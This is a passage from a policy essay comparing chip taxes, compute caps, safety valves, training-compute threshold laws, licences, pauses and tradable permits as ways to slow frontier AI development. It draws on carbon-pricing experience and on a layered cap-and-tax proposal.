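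The ceiling is also best if the regulator knows that the most eager buyers tend to do the most harm. If those buyers tend to do the least harm, a uniform tax equal to the average harm is best. Frontier developers are among the most eager buyers of chips and probably do more harm per chip than a hospital, so Kang's result supports a ceiling for each developer rather than a uniform tax.

Worst-case reasoning doesn't always favour quantities. *Robust Procurement* (2025) finds that when a government buying from a supplier is unsure about demand, fixing the price and fixing the quantity guarantee the same welfare in the worst case. Kang's conclusion is also weaker when the regulator knows the most harm a unit could do. For beneficial goods, his result is then a subsidy with two rates. The equivalent for chips would be a low tax up to some number of chips and a high tax above it, which resembles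 felipecalerof's rising tax on R&D compute.

A cap can let buyers trade permits, which moves chips to whoever values them most. Felipecalerof doubts that this suits AI, because the harm from a FLOP, unlike the harm from a tonne of carbon, depends on whether it is used in a frontier laboratory or a start-up. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* supports this doubt, finding that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes.

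### Combining a cap with a price

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) suggests combining a tax with a cap. In the best-known version, a cap with a safety valve, the government issues a limited number of permits but sells more at a fixed price if the market price reaches it. It can also set a price floor by withdrawing permits when the price falls too low.

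If marginal cost and marginal benefit in the running example are equally steep, at $1,000 a chip, the $20,000 tax and the cap of 80 do equally badly. Each loses $25,000 whenever the government misjudges willingness to pay by $10,000. The government could instead combine the two by issuing 80 permits, selling more at $25,000 each and buying them back at $15,000. Buyers would then end up with 85 chips if they were keener than expected and 75 if they were less keen, which is the best number in each case. The match is perfect only because the example has two possible outcomes. But a well-designed hybrid can't do worse on average than a tax or a cap, since the government can turn it into a tax by making the two prices equal or into a cap by setting them far apart.

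Pizer (2002), in *Combining price and quantity controls to mitigate global climate change*, argues that price controls are more efficient than quantity controls for climate policy, and that quantity controls are popular for political reasons. Adding a safety valve to a cap can make it work more like a tax while keeping its political appeal. Jacoby and Ellerman (2002), in *The "Safety Valve" and Climate Policy*, note that supporters of the safety valve also hoped it would reduce opposition from people who feared that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have high costs.

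If the risk is a sudden catastrophe, an ordinary safety valve is dangerous because it lets firms buy unlimited extra permits when demand is highest, which may be just when AI is becoming most capable. *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (Murray, Newell and Pizer, 2008) proposes a limited reserve of extra permits instead. If the danger level were known to be 85 chips, the government could issue 80 permits, hold 5 in reserve for sale at $25,000 each, and sell no more after that. Felipecalerof's combination of a rising tax and a hard cap works similarly.

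A government could also announce a tax that depends on total sales. In the steep case from the first table, the tax on each chip would be $20,000 if companies bought 80 in total, and would rise by $4,000 for each additional chip sold. Keen buyers would take 82 chips at a tax of $28,000 each, which is the right number, and the government would not need to know in advance how keen they were. It would still need to know how harm rises with the number of chips, and buyers would not know their tax bill until everyone else had bought.

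### What carbon pricing showed

Carbon prices have behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Under the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, companies know the total number of permits but not what they will cost. A permit cost about €30 in April 2006 and almost nothing by the end of 2007, because governments had issued more permits than companies needed. In February 2023 the price passed €100 for the first time. Aldy and Armitage say permit prices are inherently more uncertain than a carbon tax, so firms are less sure whether an investment in cutting emissions will pay off.

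British Columbia chose a carbon tax, which started at 10 Canadian dollars a tonne in 2008 and rose by 5 dollars a year to 30 dollars in 2012. Companies knew this schedule from the start, but the effect on emissions was much harder to know, even afterwards. Murray and Rivers's 2015 review put the reduction at 5 to 15 per cent.

In 2014, a group of north-eastern American states with a shared cap on power-station emissions created a limited reserve of 5 million extra permits, and buyers took all of them at the first auction that year. The reserve worked as intended, but it meant emissions could exceed the basic cap.

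Taxes and caps are both less certain in practice than in theory, because governments change them. The European Union began withdrawing surplus carbon permits in 2019 after years of low prices, so companies that had relied on the original number of permits were wrong about the quantity as well as the price. A chip policy would probably need changing more often, since demand for AI compute changes faster than demand for electricity. A strict chip cap might also raise prices sharply, as the 2026 shortage did when rents on some chips more than doubled.

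## Chip taxes compared with compute thresholds, licences and caps

A tax or a cap on chip sales takes effect before anyone trains a model. Most of the limits that legislatures have passed or debated apply later, to the training run. Some only require the developer to write reports, while others could stop the run.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, which takes 117 days at 30 per cent utilisation. If a chip costs $40,000 and lasts five years, the run uses up about $256 million worth of chips. A 50 per cent chip tax, passed on in full to the developer, adds $128 million. That is small compared with the billions Anthropic spends on R&D compute, so a developer of that size would go ahead with the run.

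To collect the tax, the government needs to know how many chips the developer bought and what it paid. It doesn't need to know about the training run, so disguising the run doesn't avoid the tax. The developer can avoid the tax only by using untaxed chips, such as smuggled ones or chips in a data centre abroad. The tax slows the developer mainly by leaving it with fewer chips for later experiments and runs.

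### Laws that start at a training threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose a systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same duties to models below the threshold. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

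The American state laws use a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Any developer releasing such a model must publish a short report. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Normally every three months, it must also send the state summaries of any risk assessments it makes of models it uses internally.

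New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a registration site and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in January and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

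The run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds all these thresholds. None of the laws would stop it, though the developer would pay for tests, staff and paperwork. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But disclosure slows development only if somebody acts on the information.

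### Why thresholds lose their grip

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. A fixed threshold would miss models as capable as those it once covered, while cheaper compute would push a growing number of ordinary models above it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

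Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model reason for longer or running many copies on one problem, neither of which adds to training FLOP. *AI Cap-and-Trade* estimates that OpenAI's inference uses roughly 10²⁷ FLOP a year, assuming 2.5 billion prompts a day. That is ten times the state threshold, but the threshold laws don't count inference.

Distillation is even harder to cover. An earlier version of New York's law included models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to PYMNTS and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final definition, as Morrison Foerster and National Law Review describe it, has no such clause. A company that trains a small model on the answers of a rival's model could therefore stay well below 10²⁶ operations and still gain some of that model's dangerous capabilities.

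Faivre and Cen call size thresholds "brittle" because companies can restructure to stay just below them. A chip tax avoids part of this problem because distillation and long reasoning also use taxed chips, though better algorithms weaken both the tax and the thresholds.

### Licences

Under a licensing rule, the developer can't start the run, or can't release the model, until a regulator agrees. The developer in the example would submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. To approve the run, the regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, using evidence from smaller ones. A three-month review would delay the run by three months, though the developer could use the chips for other work in the meantime. A dishonest developer could describe the run as smaller than it is, or as further training of a model that already has a licence.

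The regulator also needs a standard for "safe enough". felipecalerof points out that people disagree about whether the main danger is an AI takeover, a gradual loss of human influence or a concentration of power, and about what protection would be enough. He thinks a general slowdown might be better than fighting over that standard. Depending on the standard, the licence could be anything from a cap, if no large run can meet it, to little more than registration, if every applicant passes.

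New York's registration rule resembles a licence only in form. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. According to Morrison Foerster, the statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. It doesn't have to show that the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, so a developer that ignored the rule throughout the 117-day run would owe $117,000 plus the fees.

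### Caps and pauses

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on any single run would forbid the run in the example. The developer could still do a run with a third as much compute, and better algorithms would make each permitted run more productive. If training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year without the cap and threefold with it. Progress would then continue at about 40 per cent of its former pace, assuming the cap doesn't slow research on algorithms.

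Inspectors would have to find runs above the limit, which is easier than finding a stolen algorithm because a large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also discusses limiting the connections between chips so that nobody can join enough of them for a forbidden run, but calls such hardware enforcement highly speculative. Developers could split a run into smaller ones to stay under the limit, as they could to avoid a tax on large runs.

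A pause is a temporary cap. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. felipecalerof objects that a short pause uses up time when researchers know little about the danger, and that it may create an overhang. He would still consider a full pause if harm appears suddenly, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation takes longer than slow progress would allow. The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop the run in the example until the new department was ready, because the run is 30 times the bill's limit.

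A government could instead cap the number of chips that factories make each year. Sastry and colleagues expect such a quota to raise prices, hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute, and discourage investment in factories. The quota also wouldn't let the government choose who gets the chips.

To keep the incentive to build chip factories, Sastry and colleagues suggest a "compute reserve". The government would buy most or all leading chips at market prices, then sell or lease them at a pace it considered safe. In one illustration, the government fills half of each order from the previous six months and keeps the rest for at least another six. At Nvidia's annualised sales of $430 billion, it would hold about $108 billion of chips. If chips lost value at the rate they usually improve, this stock would lose about $20 billion in those six months, though the government could recover some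 of that by renting the chips out for harmless work. Sastry and colleagues warn that the reserve would also give officials a lot of power, and they don't recommend it outright.

### Tradable compute permits

Companies could also trade shares of a capped total, as they do with carbon permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* sets out a version for AI, with allowances measured in units of power. Each company gets a free allowance:

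allowance = its recent compute × benchmark power per FLOP × assistance factor

The benchmark could be the power use of an efficient company. The assistance factor lets the government favour or penalise particular companies, for instance by giving more allowances to those that use clean energy. A company that uses less power than the benchmark can sell its spare allowances or save them for later years.

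The paper then works out how much compute a company would choose to use:

*x* = [*k* ÷ (*a* + *b*)]^(1 ÷ (*k* + 1))

Here *x* is compute, *a* is the cost of each FLOP, *b* is the permit price and *k* describes how quickly extra compute improves the model. The free allowance doesn't appear in the formula because a company that uses a permit, even a free one, gives up the money it could have made by selling it. At the margin, the permit therefore works like a tax of *b*. If *k* is 1 and the permit price equals the cost of compute, the company uses 29 per cent less compute, just as it would under a 100 per cent tax on that cost.

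This design would do little to slow frontier development. It covers only inference, out of concern that limiting development would harm research, so the run in the example would need no permits. The free allowance also rises with a company's own compute, which means the total isn't really fixed.

A government that wanted to slow development could instead issue a fixed number of permits for R&D compute. The developer would then need permits for 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If they cost half as much per FLOP as the chips, it would pay $128 million, the same as under the chip tax. Its run would probably go ahead, and some other company would do less R&D. The permits would fix the total amount of R&D compute, but they might not stop the most dangerous run. Companies would also have a reason to label R&D as inference.

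### felipecalerof's layered proposal

In June 2026, felipecalerof proposed using caps and a tax together. He is unsure whether slowing AI is or will ever be desirable, but he thinks governments should have a good method ready. His plan has three layers:

1. A hard cap limits the compute that each company can use for R&D in a year.
2. Below the cap, a tax on R&D compute rises with the amount used. Small developers pay nothing.
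3. A separate cap limits the compute in any single training run.

The caps are meant for sudden dangers, and the tax for harms that grow smoothly. The limit on single training runs stops a company from putting its whole compute allowance into one enormous model. It also works sooner than restricting experiments, which slows the discovery of better algorithms only over the medium to long term.

He gives no numbers, but the example run can show how the layers fit together. Suppose the developer uses 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for R&D in a year, and the run takes a tenth of that. The government caps yearly R&D at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and single runs at 5 × 10²⁶, so the run is legal. The tax starts at 10²⁷ FLOP a year, so a hospital using less than that pays nothing. Above that point, the tax rate on each additional FLOP climbs steadily from zero to 200 per cent of its chip cost at the cap. The developer owes about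 $1.1 billion for the year. Cancelling the run would cut that bill by $316 million, roughly two and a half times what the 50 per cent chip tax would add to the cost of the run.

The cap matters more in the following year. If the government only doubles the cap each year, when the developer's R&D compute would otherwise quadruple, that compute soon grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI capability would then also improve half as fast.

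felipecalerof wants officials to be able to adjust all three layers as evidence comes in. They could watch tests for dangerous capabilities, the effect of AI on researchers' productivity, and the share of compute that developers devote to internal research. Since governments decide slowly, he suggests automatic limits that take effect when a measure passes a set level, or a schedule that applies unless officials override it. A company could earn a higher R&D cap by getting a safety case approved. This gives it a commercial reason to invest in safety, but it also brings back the argument over what is safe enough.

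To address unemployment, he proposes a separate tax on AI use, with higher rates for more capable models. He is less confident about this part because capability is hard to measure and companies could switch to running open models on their own machines.

He concedes that companies could relabel R&D or split up, that some uses are hard to classify, and that caps on individual companies let followers catch up. He also concedes other difficulties with the limits on R&D:

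- R&D consists of many small jobs, so it is harder to monitor than one big training run.
- The estimate that final runs take a tenth of R&D compute comes mainly from one company in one year, and the share could change.
- As chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries become able to exceed the limit, and they gain more by doing so.
- Spending longer just below a dangerous level gives thieves more time to steal a model. If nobody uses the time to prepare, the slowdown could do net harm.

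He is also torn about when to create these powers. A weak version now would be easier to strengthen later, but a government that has the power to slow AI may use it when another policy would work better.

### How the instruments compare

| | Chip tax | Threshold law | Licence | Compute cap | Tradable R&D permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of slowing | Low while chips are scarce | Very low | Depends on how often the regulator refuses | High if enforced | High for the total, low for one developer |
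| Precision | Poor | Fair at first, then worse | Best in principle | Good for large developers | Poor if permits move to the riskiest users |
| Information needed | Chip sales and prices | Training FLOP and revenue | Likely dangers of each model | FLOP by run or by use | R&D FLOP and permit holdings |
| Main ways to evade it | Smuggling, moving abroad | Distillation, splitting runs | Misdescribing a run | Relabelling R&D, splitting runs or companies | Relabelling R&D |
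| Speed of adjustment | Slow if Congress sets the rate | Slow if legislators set the level | Case by case | Fast if an agency sets the level | Price adjusts at once, total more slowly |
| Cost to harmless uses | High | Low | Low if limited to large runs | Low if limited to frontier R&D | Low if small users are exempt |

A chip tax requires officials to know less about developers than thresholds, licences or caps do, which is also why it is imprecise. More precise policies require them to know more about what happens inside a company. A licence would in principle let officials stop a dangerous training run and allow a harmless one of the same size, but only if they could tell the two apart beforehand, which nobody can yet do reliably.

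The tax also does better in the evasion row, at least within one country. Counting chips as they leave a handful of factories is easier than deciding whether a job on a developer's servers is research. The tax does worse across borders, because taxing chips in only one country leads to leakage. A national cap has a similar problem if it covers only domestic data centres, though a government could apply it to a company's compute worldwide.

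### The route through Congress

Most controversial bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, but a tax can pass by simple majority through budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen consider this a significant advantage. Under reconciliation, opponents can ask to remove any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. A chip tax that raises billions should survive such a challenge, but a compute cap or licensing rule almost certainly would not. A tax so high that nobody paid it might also fail.

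Congress has used reconciliation for a corrective charge before. In 2022 it put one on methane emissions from oil and gas companies, and in 2025 a different majority used reconciliation to postpone the charge until 2034. A chip tax passed this way would be equally easy to undo. The House would also have to pass the tax and the president would have to sign it, and Trump has warned against slowing data centre construction in the US.

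Faivre and Cen add that tax agencies already have auditors, company records and familiar procedures, whereas a licensing body would have to recruit people who can judge frontier models. A chip tax could therefore start sooner. But Congress would probably have to write any regular increases into the original law, since it can't count on passing a new tax bill each time AI advances.

### A chip tax with caps, and without them

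Where a cap already holds developers back, a small chip tax doesn't slow them further. Suppose a developer can buy only 80 chips under the cap but would pay $30,000 above the normal price for one more. A tax of $20,000 per chip is less than that, so the developer still buys 80. The tax reduces its profit and raises money for the government.

A chip tax can still help if the cap covers only R&D. Under such a cap, a developer can buy unlimited chips for inference and later switch them to training, either secretly or when the cap ends. Taxing all chips keeps that stock smaller. Inspectors could also use the sales records to see how much compute a company could be using, which makes it harder to disguise R&D as inference. However, a government could get these records from a chip registry without a tax, and felipecalerof's tax on R&D compute would cost harmless users less.

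If Congress won't pass a cap, a chip tax strong enough to replace one is unlikely to pass either. A tax that halved the growth rate of compute might have to reach 400 per cent after two years. The tax would need only a simple majority, but senators who reject a cap because it would hurt the industry would object to that rate for the same reason. A flat 100 per cent tax would be easier to pass, but while chips are scarce it would delay frontier models by only about a month.

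A modest tax could pay for the inspectors and testers that a later cap or licence would need. New York already does this on a small scale by charging large developers for the cost of running its law. Faivre and Cen see taxes as a complement to other rules, useful while governments build the capacity to enforce those rules. They also list the risk that a developer may treat the tax as a fee and carry on as before, which applies especially to a rich developer in a race.
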